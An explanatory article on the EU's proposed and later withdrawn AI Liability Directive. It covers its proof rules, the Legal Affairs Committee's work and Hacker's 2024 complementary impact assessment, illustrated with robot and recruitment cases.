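# The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive and the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee

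## Why AI harm is hard to litigate, and what Parliament asked for in 2020

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to govern compensation for harm involving artificial intelligence. The law would have helped people who suffered such harm prove their claims in national courts by allowing court orders to hand over evidence and by creating a presumption about what caused the damage. The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) handled the proposal until the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. The committee's rapporteur, the member who drafts its report and leads its negotiations, was Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right European People's Party, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file.

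### Fault, strict liability and the problem of proof

The proposal dealt with non-contractual liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm when the claim does not rest on a contract. For example, a pedestrian hurt in a collision with a delivery robot has no contract with whoever runs it. Such claims are usually based on fault, so the victim must prove a wrongful act or omission, damage, and a causal link between them. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault. Legislatures tend to reserve strict liability for people who benefit from exposing the public to a risk, such as car owners or nuclear plant operators.

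One accident can give rise to several claims. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal, gives the example of a road accident. The victim may have a fault claim against a careless driver, a strict liability claim against the vehicle's owner and, if the car was defective, a product claim against the manufacturer.

AI affects the evidence in a case more than the law that applies. The same report gives the example of a company that runs a fleet of cleaning robots in a city, with one employee supervising them remotely. A robot fails to detect a colourful pushchair parked in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, and hits the pushchair. The baby is injured, and the father, who sees it happen, suffers psychological trauma. The robot's vision system may have made an error, its supplier may have held back an update, or the cleaning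 company may not have installed one. The supervisor may have been inattentive or had a faulty screen, or someone may have jammed the sensors.

The family has to choose among these explanations before it knows whom to sue, and then has to show what that person did wrong. Proving causation is even harder. An expert with access to the robot's logs might rule out jamming and find a correlation between the missed pushchair and the decision to keep moving, but the Commission thought it would probably still be impossible to establish a clear causal link between a particular input and the collision. This is partly because the robot acted autonomously, in a way no human had fixed in advance. Its workings may also be too opaque for anyone to reconstruct how the inputs produced that action. The robot also combines separate systems for perception, route planning and control, often from different suppliers.

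An economic study for the European Commission forecast substantial extra burdens on victims in almost all the national legal systems it covered, often more than doubling the fees for legal and technical expertise. In Austria, it estimated that lawyers' fees would rise by about EUR 6,500 to EUR 58,000. In 2022 the Commission knew of no court case in which the problem had arisen, since most of the AI systems it had in mind were not yet on the market.

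AI harm is hard to litigate mainly when a system acts without a human in between. If a doctor reads a diagnostic suggestion from an AI system and acts on it, a court can examine the doctor's decision in the ordinary way, and the Commission left such cases out of its description of the problem. Software that follows fixed rules is no harder to litigate than any other program.

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a scholarly paper on the burden of proof, reports that researchers had found causation hard to prove for AI systems under both fault-based regimes and defect-based ones, which do not require proof of fault. In the Commission's public consultation, 67% of respondents agreed that it could be difficult to link damage from highly autonomous AI to a liable person, but among business respondents 45% disagreed and 36% agreed. On the narrower question of whether opaque and complex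 AI could make the conditions of liability hard to prove, 41% of businesses agreed and 28% disagreed.

### The AI Act, the Product Liability Directive and the proposal

The Commission designed the AI Liability Directive to work alongside two other laws. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets safety and transparency duties, with the strictest for high-risk AI systems such as those used in recruitment. Authorities can fine companies that break these duties, but the fines don't compensate the people harmed. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, provides compensation on a strict liability basis, but only for defective products. Other claims fall under national law, where the AI Liability Directive would have helped with proof.

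| | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevention, backed by fines | Compensation for harm from defective products | Easier proof in national fault claims |
| Who can sue | The Act gives victims no general right to compensation | Individuals | Individuals, companies and public bodies |
| Whom they can sue | – | The manufacturer of the product or of a defective component; for manufacturers outside the EU, also the importer or representative; in some cases a distributor or online platform | Anyone at fault under national law, including the provider (who develops the system or markets it under its own name) and the deployer (who uses it) |
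| For which damage | – | Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for work; loss of non-professional data | Whatever national law compensates, which may include lost profit or discrimination |
| What the claimant must prove | – | Defect, damage, and the causal link between them | Fault, damage, and that the AI system gave rise to the damage; the court could presume the link between the fault and the system's output |

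*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that fitted software badly. Under the old rules, as the Commission read them, the family in the robot case could not pursue a software producer, and the manufacturer was not liable for a defect introduced by a later download. The new directive defines software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates within their control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. It does not cover free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

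The new directive has its own rules on evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who makes a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, within limits that protect trade secrets. Article 10 then lists situations in which the court presumes a defect:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the damage in question;
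- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, AI cases could qualify as technically complex, and a breach of the AI Act could itself trigger the presumption of a defect.

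Claimants now get a good deal of help with proof when a defective product causes harm. The family could use the directive against the robot's manufacturer, but a complaint that the cleaning company supervised its fleet badly remains a fault claim under national law. So does a claim by a business, or by a job applicant who suffers discrimination. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, so a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault when the agent injures someone, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, but not when it only loses the customer's money.

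The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 law. A correction in May 2026 settled the wording of the start date as "after 8 December", and many older summaries are a day out. Member states have until 9 December to pass implementing legislation, and not all are ready. Days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

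### What Parliament requested in October 2020

Parliament had asked for much stronger rules two years before the Commission made its proposal. The Commission proposes EU laws, but Parliament can request a proposal, and on 20 October 2020 it did so with a complete draft attached. Voss also led the work on that text, which Parliament adopted by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020).

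Parliament wanted a regulation, which applies directly and identically in every member state, rather than a directive, which each state must write into its own law. The draft in the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) was aimed at operators, meaning both those who control the risk of running an AI system and benefit from it, and those who continuously define its features and supply data and essential support. Parliament compared the operator to a car owner and expected the operator to be the first visible contact for many victims.

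Under Parliament's 2020 proposal, operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable for harm unless it was caused by force majeure. They could not escape liability by showing that they had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously, and they would have to carry liability insurance. An annex would list every high-risk system, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. "High risk" had a narrower meaning here than it later had in the AI Act. Parliament had in mind autonomous systems that could harm people at random, such as passers-by in a public square, and it accepted that such technology was still very rare.

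In return for strict liability, Parliament proposed capping operators' compensation payments at EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Each cap applied to the combined claims of all victims of a single operation of the same system. If one malfunction had injured four people, each with losses of EUR 1 million, each would have received EUR 500,000. Parliament also suggested that member states set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional events in which losses far exceeded the caps, implicitly acknowledging that victims of a large accident could otherwise be left well short.

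For all other AI systems, the draft kept fault-based liability but presumed that the operator was at fault. An operator could avoid liability by proving either that it had chosen a suitable system, put it properly into operation, monitored it and regularly installed updates, or that someone had activated the system without the operator's knowledge despite all reasonable precautions. If a hacker had caused the damage and was untraceable or had no money, the operator would have had to pay.

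### Why the Commission chose a milder approach

The Commission took up the concern about proof and postponed most of the rest. It compared three options. The first was to adopt proof rules alone. The second added strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance. The third, which the Commission chose, was to adopt the proof rules first and review strict liability and insurance five years later.

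The Commission left concepts such as fault and damage alone, partly because they differ a good deal between member states and it doubted that governments would agree on a regulation that cut across them. It chose the rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes a fact unless the defendant disproves it, as the least intrusive tool. It rejected a general reversal of the burden of proof because it thought higher liability risks might hamper innovation. Its plan went further than Parliament's in one respect, since the proof rules would have applied to claims against anyone at fault, not only operators.

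The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) reports that most business respondents to the consultation called strict liability disproportionate, while smaller firms in particular were more open to easing the burden of proof. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance.

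The Commission also said it needed more information about AI and its uses before deciding on strict liability. This argument was awkward because a shortage of cases is a reason against legislating at all, not only against strict liability. The Commission answered that companies and insurers needed certainty before the products arrived.

The economic case rested largely on that point. In a 2020 survey, 43% of firms that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs a claim, so a company selling across the EU has to deal with 27 liability regimes. Several governments, including those of Czechia, Italy and Poland, had signalled initiatives of their own. The Commission's consultants estimated that common rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border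 trade by 5 to 7% compared with no EU action. The Commission put the added value of the EU's AI market at between about EUR 500 million and EUR 1.1 billion in 2025. It weighed this against an increase in liability insurance premiums of EUR 5.35 million to EUR 16.1 million a year across the EU, according to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022).

These figures deserve some caution, and they later drew criticism. The Commission acknowledged that it lacked the data to quantify the effects properly and had assessed them mainly qualitatively. The survey result is also ambiguous, because a firm that names liability as an obstacle may be worried about unclear rules or about having to pay. A law that helps claimants win addresses only the worry about unclear rules.

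The proposal then entered the ordinary legislative procedure. In this procedure, the responsible committee of Parliament (here JURI) votes on its rapporteur's report, and the full Parliament, called the plenary, votes on the result. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, negotiates as Parliament's equal, and a directive becomes law only if both adopt the same text.

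## How the 2022 proposal would have helped a claimant

The AI Liability Directive would have created no new right to compensation, only help with proving claims under national law.

Suppose an employer buys a recruitment system from a software company and lets it reject applications without anyone at the employer reading them. The system rejects a well-qualified applicant, who suspects that it discriminates against people of a certain ethnic background. Under the AI Act, the system is high-risk, the software company is its provider and the employer is its deployer. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022) also gave AI recruitment as an example of a case where victims would need help getting evidence.

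### Who could use the directive

Under Articles 1 and 2, the European Commission's proposal covered only fault-based, non-contractual claims for damage that an AI system caused through its output or its failure to produce one when it should have. The applicant could sue the employer, the software company or both. Victims' heirs could also sue, as could an insurer that had paid the victim and taken over the claim, or an organisation acting for many victims who could not afford to sue alone.

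National law would still have defined fault and damage and set the standard of proof. Member states could also have kept or introduced rules more favourable to claimants, including strict liability or a full reversal of the burden of proof. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023) objected in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)* that victims' treatment would still depend on the country they were in, and that companies might favour countries with laxer liability laws. This is a fair criticism of the Commission's promise of legal certainty across 27 countries, although the directive would at least have set a common minimum.

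The law professor Hacker (2022) explains in *The European AI Liability Directives* that EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant presents facts suggesting discrimination. Many victims cannot gather even those facts. In its *Meister* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that they have no right to the information, although a court may count a refusal to provide it against the defendant. Article 3 of the proposal would have given them a way to get it when the AI system was high-risk.

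### Getting the evidence

The applicant would first have to ask the employer or the software company for the evidence. If they refused, the applicant could ask a court to order disclosure before filing a claim for damages. In many countries claimants pay court fees or a deposit when they sue, and Hacker expects a request for evidence alone to cost much less. With the evidence, the applicant could work out which company to sue, or drop the matter if nothing in it supported a claim.

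To obtain an order, the applicant would have had to present facts and evidence that made a claim for damages plausible. The proposal did not define plausibility. A bare suspicion would not have been enough, but the proposal can hardly have required proof that the system was biased, since that is what the applicant is trying to find out. The applicant might show that the CV met every requirement in the advertisement, that the rejection arrived within minutes, and that someone with a nearly identical CV and a different-sounding name got an interview.

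Ziosi and colleagues feared that the vague wording would discourage people without expert knowledge and let companies dismiss their claims as implausible. Hacker proposed requiring only evidence of the damage and of an AI system's involvement, except where the claimant was a competitor who might be after trade secrets.

The court would have had to limit its order to what was necessary and proportionate. The applicant might get only the parts of the training data and test results that bear on discrimination. If the material contained trade secrets, the court could restrict who saw the documents or attended the hearing. If the applicant had already sued the employer, the court could order the software company to provide evidence only after the applicant had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the employer.

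A company could refuse the applicant's initial request without penalty, but if a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed a court order to hand over evidence in its possession, the court would presume the breach of duty that the applicant had wanted the evidence to prove. For example, if the applicant sued the software company and it withheld its training data despite an order, the court would presume that the data fell short of the AI Act's standards unless the company proved otherwise. The presumption applied only to a defendant's own disobedience, so if the applicant sued only the employer, the software company's disobedience would not count against the employer.

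### The link the court would presume

Suppose the software company trained the system on unrepresentative data. The applicant has to show that the data led to the rejection and that the rejection led to a loss. Article 4 would have required the court to presume the first link, but the applicant would still have had to prove the second.

The presumption covers the harder link. Systems trained on representative data also make mistakes, so this one might have rejected the applicant anyway. To rule that out, the applicant would need to show how a differently trained system would have judged the same CV. Under Article 4(1), the court would presume the answer on three conditions:

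- The claimant has proved the defendant's fault, or the court has presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault must consist in breaching a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault influenced the system's output.
- The claimant has proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

Poor training data could plausibly have influenced the rejection. A failure to register the system with an authority would not have triggered the presumption, because in the Commission's view it could not have influenced the rejection.

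Hacker expected claimants to have little trouble proving that the output caused the damage, because the output affects them directly. This seems truer of an injury than of a lost job. If national law compensates people for the discrimination itself, the automatic rejection may be enough. If the applicant claims lost salary, the court may ask whether the employer would have hired them, and the proposed directive did not help with that question.

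### Different rules for different defendants

The Commission adjusted these conditions according to the system and the defendant.

| Claim against | Fault that counts | Further limit on the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Only a breach of the AI Act's rules on data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, or corrective action | It does not apply if the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably access enough evidence and expertise to prove the link |
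| Deployer of a high-risk system | Failure to follow the instructions for use, to monitor the system or to suspend it where appropriate; use of irrelevant input data; breach of other duties of care | The same |
| Anyone, if the system is not high-risk | Breach of any duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage | It applies only if the court finds it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link |
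| A private, non-professional user | Breach of a duty of care, as above | It applies only if the user materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or failed to set them when required and able to do so |

Hacker identified a flaw in the rules for deployers. Suppose the instructions require a recruiter to check every rejection, and the employer skips the check. The employer is at fault, but the recruiter would have seen the rejection only after the system produced it. The employer can therefore reply that the check would not have changed the output, and this rebuts the presumption, which covers only the link between fault and output. Hacker wanted courts to presume instead that the missing oversight caused the damage.

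A failure to monitor the system over time fits into the proposal more easily. An employer that had followed the results for several months might have noticed a pattern and suspended the system before the applicant applied, which would have prevented the automatic rejection. Hacker calls a similar argument far-fetched, but it seems reasonable for a system that handles thousands of applications.

The exception for reasonably accessible evidence was meant to encourage companies to document their systems well and share the records, since doing so might let them avoid the presumption. A claimant who obtained disclosure could therefore lose the presumption. The text also left open whether a claimant who could hire an expensive expert has reasonable access to expertise. Hacker thinks not, because the Commission wanted to spare claimants unnecessary expense and cited only the AI Act's documentation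 and logs as examples of accessible evidence.

Private users would have had the most protection. Someone who bought an AI product and switched it on for its intended purpose would not have faced the presumption. In Hacker's example, the presumption would have applied to an owner who put an AI lawnmower on a gravel path, where it kicked up a pebble that hit a pedestrian.

Any defendant could rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that something else caused the damage. The software company might show that the job required a driving licence, that the applicant had none, and that the system rejected everyone without one. Hacker argued that defendants should not be able to rebut the presumption merely by pointing out that nearly all machine learning systems make some errors, since they could say this in every case.

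### If a recruiter makes the decision

Now suppose the system only gives the applicant a low score, and a recruiter reads it and rejects the application. Recital 15, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, excludes damage that follows from a human assessment and a human act when the AI system only provided information or advice. The applicant would lose both the disclosure order and the presumption, and would have to rely on existing national rules, including those on discrimination.

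Recitals are not binding in themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Article 2 limited claims to damage caused by an AI output. The European Commission reasoned that when a person acts on an AI system's suggestion, such as a doctor acting on a suggested diagnosis, a court can trace the damage to that person's own act.

This is convincing if the recruiter discriminated, but much less so if the recruiter relied in good faith on a biased score. The applicant then needs to know why the score was low, which may be as hard to discover as the reason for an automatic rejection. An employer might also have tried to avoid the directive by having a recruiter approve every rejection, although a court could find that someone who approves hundreds of scores without looking at the applications has not made an assessment. Hacker adds that a literal reading of recital 15 would make Article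 4's rule on oversight by deployers largely pointless.

### If the system is not high-risk

If the AI Act did not classify the system that automatically rejected the applicant as high-risk, the applicant could not use Article 3. A court could not order disclosure under the directive, or presume a breach if the company withheld evidence. The Commission did not want to make the companies behind lower-risk systems keep records that the AI Act did not require of them.

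Hacker called this restriction the biggest problem with the disclosure rules. He thought it made little sense because claimants could obtain evidence about such systems from manufacturers under the Product Liability Directive anyway. That directive would not help this applicant, since it does not cover discrimination.

The court could still presume that the company's fault led to the rejection if it found that the applicant would have excessive difficulty proving the link. The system's opacity and autonomy could justify that finding, and the applicant would not have to explain how the system worked or why this made proof harder. More kinds of fault would also count, because the claim against the software company would no longer depend on the closed list of AI Act breaches. However, without disclosure the applicant would struggle to prove any kind of fault.

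### Proving fault in a system the claimant cannot inspect

The main objection to the proposal applies to high-risk systems too. Unless a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order, the claimant had to prove fault before the court would presume anything about causation, and claimants cannot normally look inside the system. Hacker points out that even an expert may need to examine large amounts of data to say whether a training set was representative. The claimant would have to pay for that work before knowing whether there was anything to find. The documents would also be hard to read, because the AI Act's technical disclosures are written for developers and regulators, not for the claimants, lawyers and judges who have to interpret them in a lawsuit.

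Ziosi and colleagues concluded that the directive would shift the claimant's burden from proving fault to obtaining and understanding the evidence. They also described victims who would never ask for that evidence. For example, a woman may not realise that a system shows her advertisements for lower-paid jobs than it shows men, because she never sees the better ones.

The Commission answered that disclosure would let victims "find out what went wrong", and that a company that defied a disclosure order would face a presumption of fault. It also said that a general reversal of the burden of proof might hamper innovation.

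The argument that disclosure helps claimants is strong when the company has relevant records. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document matters such as accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts. If the software company's own tests showed that the system performed worse for one ethnic group, those results would greatly help the applicant prove fault.

The proposal would have given a claimant little help if the company had never run the relevant tests. Article 3 covered only evidence at the company's disposal, so a company without test results would have had nothing to disclose and would not have disobeyed an order. The claimant could not have relied on the missing paperwork either, because the AI Act's duty to draw up technical documentation was not on the closed list of breaches that triggered the presumption against providers. A company that kept no records could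 therefore have ended up better off than one that kept them and hid them. Hacker proposed extending disclosure to evidence that the law requires a company to have, even if the company had to create it for the case.

The argument about innovation rested partly on consultation responses in which businesses opposed reversing the burden of proof. Those responses do not measure how far a reversal would have reduced businesses' use of AI. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden once a claimant has presented facts that suggest discrimination, so employers in cases like the applicant's already face a version of this rule. There were also options between the Commission's proposal and a full reversal. Hacker, for instance, suggested that courts should presume fault after an obvious malfunction, much as they presume a defect in product liability cases.

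The think tank cep criticised the proposal from the other direction. It argued that the presumption of causality already amounted to a reversal of the burden of proof, and doubted that the EU treaty article the Commission relied on allowed it. Cep was right about the burden of proof for the link between fault and output, which the defendant would have to disprove once the conditions were met. But it overstated the effect on the case as a whole, since the claimant would usually have proved fault by then and would also have to prove that the output caused the damage.

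In case these rules proved too weak, Article 5 provided for a review of insurance and of strict liability for operators. Member states would have supplied data every year under a monitoring programme. They would have had two years from the directive's entry into force to write it into national law, and the Commission would have had another five to report. Victims whose claims failed for lack of proof in the meantime might have waited around seven years just for that report.

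### The July 2024 update

On 24 July 2024 the European Commission's staff sent national governments a version of the proposal updated to match the final AI Act. Most of the changes were technical, such as replacing "user" with "deployer" and renumbering references to the Act.

The update also added to the faults that would count against the deployer of a high-risk system. The 2022 text had covered input data irrelevant to the system's purpose, and the new text added data that was not sufficiently representative. Failure to monitor the system, or to suspend it where appropriate, became a separate ground. This would have strengthened the applicant's argument that the employer should have noticed the pattern of rejections and stopped using the system. The three conditions for presuming causality stayed the same, as did the exclusion of cases in which a person makes the decision with advice from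 the system.

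## The Legal Affairs Committee orders a second impact assessment, 2022 to January 2025

The updated text came almost two years after the original, and Parliament had made little progress on the file by then. As the committee responsible, JURI would choose which amendments to put to the plenary, or recommend that Parliament reject the proposal. Two other committees would give it non-binding opinions. According to the European Parliament, Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, was to draft the opinion of the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO). The civil liberties committee, LIBE, chose Voss, who was also JURI's rapporteur.

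### Waiting for the AI Act

The proposal took its definition of a high-risk system and its list of breaches that would count against a provider from the AI Act. While Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, nobody could say exactly which companies the liability rules would affect or which breaches would count against them. Parliament therefore suspended its discussions of the proposal until it had adopted the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS, 2023), Parliament's in-house research department, had already noted concerns about harm to innovation and the interplay between EU and national rules.

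The Product Liability Directive could proceed in the meantime. JURI and IMCO approved a joint position on it on 9 October 2023 by 33 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position*, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal that December. Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* mistakenly describes the December deal as one on the AI Liability Directive. Parliament and the Council never reached a deal on that directive.

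By the time the AI Act was ready in mid-2024, the Product Liability Directive, which covered software, was also close to adoption. This raised the question of whether victims still needed a separate law for AI. In early July, Voss was worried about overlap but confident that there were enough "loopholes" to justify continuing work on the AI Liability Directive, according to Sasdelli in *Proposed liability rules aim to shape AI responsibilities*.

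JURI had asked EPRS before that summer for a complementary impact assessment, mainly to establish whether the directive was still worth having. The research questions also covered strict liability, liability for software in general, the definition of AI, the choice of risk categories and the disclosure rules.

EPRS chose Philipp Hacker to write the study for JURI. He knew the proposal very well and had already made up his mind about much of it, having called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" in the subtitle of a working paper. Several of the study's recommendations had appeared in that paper.

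### What the Commission had left out

EPRS published Hacker's study, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, on 19 September 2024. Hacker evaluated the Commission's impact assessment and examined how the proposal fitted with the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. He concluded that the EU still needed the AI Liability Directive, but with a much wider scope.

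He found that the Commission had explored too few options and abridged its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* lists the options he thought deserved more attention: a regulation, strict liability with caps on compensation, a wider set of presumptions of negligence, and a full but rebuttable reversal of the burden of proof. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* adds that he faulted the Commission for ignoring the water and energy that AI consumes.

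The Commission had at least given reasons against a regulation and a general reversal of the burden of proof. Hacker's criticism is stronger on liability caps. Parliament had proposed them in 2020 to make strict liability bearable for operators, and a version without caps will look more expensive. The Commission's internal reviewers had also been uneasy, and the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) rated a draft of the assessment "positive with reservations".

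### Harm that the other two laws miss

The case for keeping the directive rested on kinds of damage that the Product Liability Directive does not compensate. LexBlog lists five from the study:

- discrimination;
- violations of personality rights and other fundamental rights, for instance when a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal;
- damage to property used for work, such as a machine that a warehouse robot wrecks;
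- purely financial loss;
- damage to the climate and the environment.

The 2022 proposal already helped with claims for any harm that national law compensates, so Hacker mainly wanted the text to state clearly that this included discrimination. Environmental damage is harder to cover. A large model's electricity use may contribute to climate change, but no particular person can easily show that it caused their loss, and making it easier to prove the link between a company's fault and an AI output would not change that.

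The study also noted that claimants cannot use the Product Liability Directive against private users, such as the lawnmower owner in Hacker's earlier example.

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, but provides only administrative fines for violations. The 2022 proposal tied disclosure of evidence to high-risk systems and did not mention banned ones. On a literal reading, a victim of a banned system could have had a harder time getting evidence than a victim of a legal high-risk one. Hacker suggested either strict liability for damage from banned systems or presumptions of fault and causality that the defendant could not rebut. This is one of his easier recommendations to defend, because there is no need to protect innovation in banned systems.

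He also thought the Act's high-risk list was a poor guide to liability because it reflected risks to society more than risks to individuals. An autonomous car can kill someone, yet the Act leaves most requirements for cars to older transport laws. The list includes AI that sets prices for life and health insurance but not for other kinds, such as home insurance.

Hacker proposed applying the directive's rules on high-risk systems to a new category of "high-impact" systems. This category would include the AI Act's high-risk systems, general-purpose AI, autonomous vehicles and other transport systems under the older laws, and insurance applications beyond life and health.

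### General-purpose AI

The Commission had published its proposal two months before the release of ChatGPT. General-purpose AI, which people can use for many tasks, fitted awkwardly into a law organised around specific high-risk uses. In his working paper, Hacker had wanted the high-risk rules to apply to such systems only when someone used them for a high-risk purpose, such as recruitment. In 2024 he put all general-purpose AI in the high-impact category, so the stricter rules would also cover a chatbot used for casual conversation.

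The recommendation would let claimants ask a court to order disclosure about a general-purpose system. If the developer had breached Article 55 of the AI Act, the court would also presume that the breach led to the harmful output. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and document serious incidents. A developer that skipped the required evaluation would therefore have to show that skipping it had not led to the output that harmed the claimant.

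MediaLaws objected that it was unclear what a developer had to do to "mitigate possible systemic risks". A code of practice was supposed to explain this, but only a first draft existed in November 2024, and developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The objection is strongest for the duty to reduce risks, since it is much easier to tell whether a developer ran an evaluation at all.

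It is less certain how much victims of chatbots needed this help. Kroet, in *EU lawmaker canvasses business to weigh scope AI liability rules*, reported that the study pointed to problems with large language models because they fell outside the Product Liability Directive. That claim is too broad for the new directive, which covers software and any AI in it. However, the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* describes a debate over how far the directive reaches. In the United States, people are suing chatbot and social media companies over designs that they say contributed to addiction, depression or suicide. Whether similar claims could succeed under the new directive depends on whether those services count as software or are sufficiently connected with it. The directive does leave a clear gap where the harm is a false accusation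 or lost money.

### Strict liability for some systems

Hacker set out arguments for and against strict liability. It would simplify compensation, give companies a reason to prevent the harm their systems cause by making them pay for it, and help to enforce safety rules. But it might discourage companies, especially small ones, from developing or using AI, and might encourage vexatious lawsuits, particularly over immaterial harm. People could also lose access to beneficial systems that companies decided not to offer.

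The study discussed a mixed framework, with strict liability for some systems and fault-based liability for others. Hacker's working paper gives the clearest idea of how he might divide them. He distinguished systems that should not cause harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI, from systems that unavoidably disadvantage some people when they work properly, such as credit scoring systems, which have to turn some applicants down. He proposed strict liability for high-risk systems of the first kind and rebuttable presumptions for the second, since strict liability for every rejection would make no sense. Small companies would face presumptions too, and consumers would generally be liable only for fault.

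This distinction is useful, though some systems would fall on both sides of it. A medical triage system necessarily makes some patients wait, and may also make a mistake that kills one.

In 2024 Hacker recommended a more detailed assessment of whether future versions of the directive should include general strict liability, according to Inside Privacy. He did not ask Parliament to add it straight away, so the title of Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* overstates his position. MediaLaws complained that he had listed the competing interests without proposing how to balance them, which seems fair. This left JURI in an awkward position, because it had ordered the second assessment partly to make up for the first's thin treatment of strict liability and now had a recommendation for a third.

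### From an AI directive to a software regulation

Hacker's most ambitious recommendation was to replace the AI directive with a regulation on liability for software. According to the law firm Noerr's summary, he argued that modern software without AI can be complex enough to make fault and causation as hard to prove as with AI. The Commission had assumed that ordinary software, which follows fixed rules, poses no special problem of proof.

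Including all software would also avoid arguments about what counts as AI. Suppose a bank's system refuses someone a loan using thousands of rules that programmers wrote by hand. The customer may find it as hard to understand as a machine learning system, but under the 2022 proposal the bank could argue that it was not AI and that the directive did not apply. As a less drastic alternative, Hacker suggested guidelines for distinguishing AI from traditional software. MediaLaws preferred a checklist of technical characteristics in an annex that the EU could update.

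For software without AI, courts would presume causality only if it was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove, as the Commission had proposed for AI systems that were not high-risk. MediaLaws pointed out that courts were supposed to judge this difficulty by features of AI such as autonomy and opacity, which would be little help with ordinary software. Developers of ordinary software also have no equivalent of the AI Act's requirements to follow if they want to avoid liability. The study's approach would have solved one problem of definition but created another, and many companies would have had to consider AI law for the first time.

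The choice of a regulation matters most to companies that sell in several countries. Under the 2022 proposal, a firm selling the same recruitment system in all 27 member states might have found that one country applied only the minimum rules while another reversed the burden of proof completely. The firm would have had to check each country's rules to know what records to keep and how much insurance to buy.

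| What the firm needs to know | Directive of 2022 | Regulation on proof only | Regulation that fully harmonises liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find the rules on disclosure and presumptions | 27 national laws | One EU text | One EU text |
| Whether a country can help claimants more | Yes | Only if the regulation allows it | No |
| Who defines fault and damage | Each country | Each country | The EU, for everything the regulation covers |

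A regulation limited to the rules on proof would therefore have removed only some of the differences. If one country allowed compensation for a rejected applicant's distress and another did not, the firm would still have owed different amounts for the same mistake. In his working paper, Hacker had called for a single, fully harmonising regulation to replace both liability directives, and in 2024 he again suggested turning the Product Liability Directive into a regulation.

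The more a regulation helps the firm, the more national law it replaces. Linklaters called the proposals for strict liability and a regulation "extremely far-reaching and controversial" because they would interfere deeply with national liability systems. The study acknowledged that some countries might have to break with their legal traditions. LexBlog noted that a regulation on AI liability became less likely soon after the study appeared, when the EU adopted the new product liability law as a directive. The idea of a regulation was already familiar to JURI, because Parliament had wanted one in 2020.

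### Evidence, defences and sharing the cost

Hacker also wanted to fix the proposal's rules on proof. He repeated his call to make disclosure easier for all claimants except competitors, but added that claimants might also have to show that it was not implausible that the system had caused the damage. MediaLaws replied that a claimant who is not a competitor today may become one later, and called for strict limits on how claimants could use the disclosed documents.

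Companies would have to present the evidence in a form that consumers or their lawyers, not just engineers, could easily understand. This would be difficult if even the developers could not explain why a system had produced a particular output, and according to MediaLaws, the EU would need separate duties to make AI explainable in advance.

A lack of human oversight would also trigger a presumption, which would close the gap Hacker had identified in his working paper. In return, a defendant company could rebut the presumption of causality if it had remedied its breach of the AI Act.

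Other recommendations concerned cases in which several companies share responsibility. For example, an employer may use a recruitment system that a small software firm built on a large developer's model. If a court orders the employer to pay EUR 90,000 and the other two companies are also liable, the employer will want to recover part of the money from them. National laws differ on how to do this, and the large developer may have excluded such claims in its contract.

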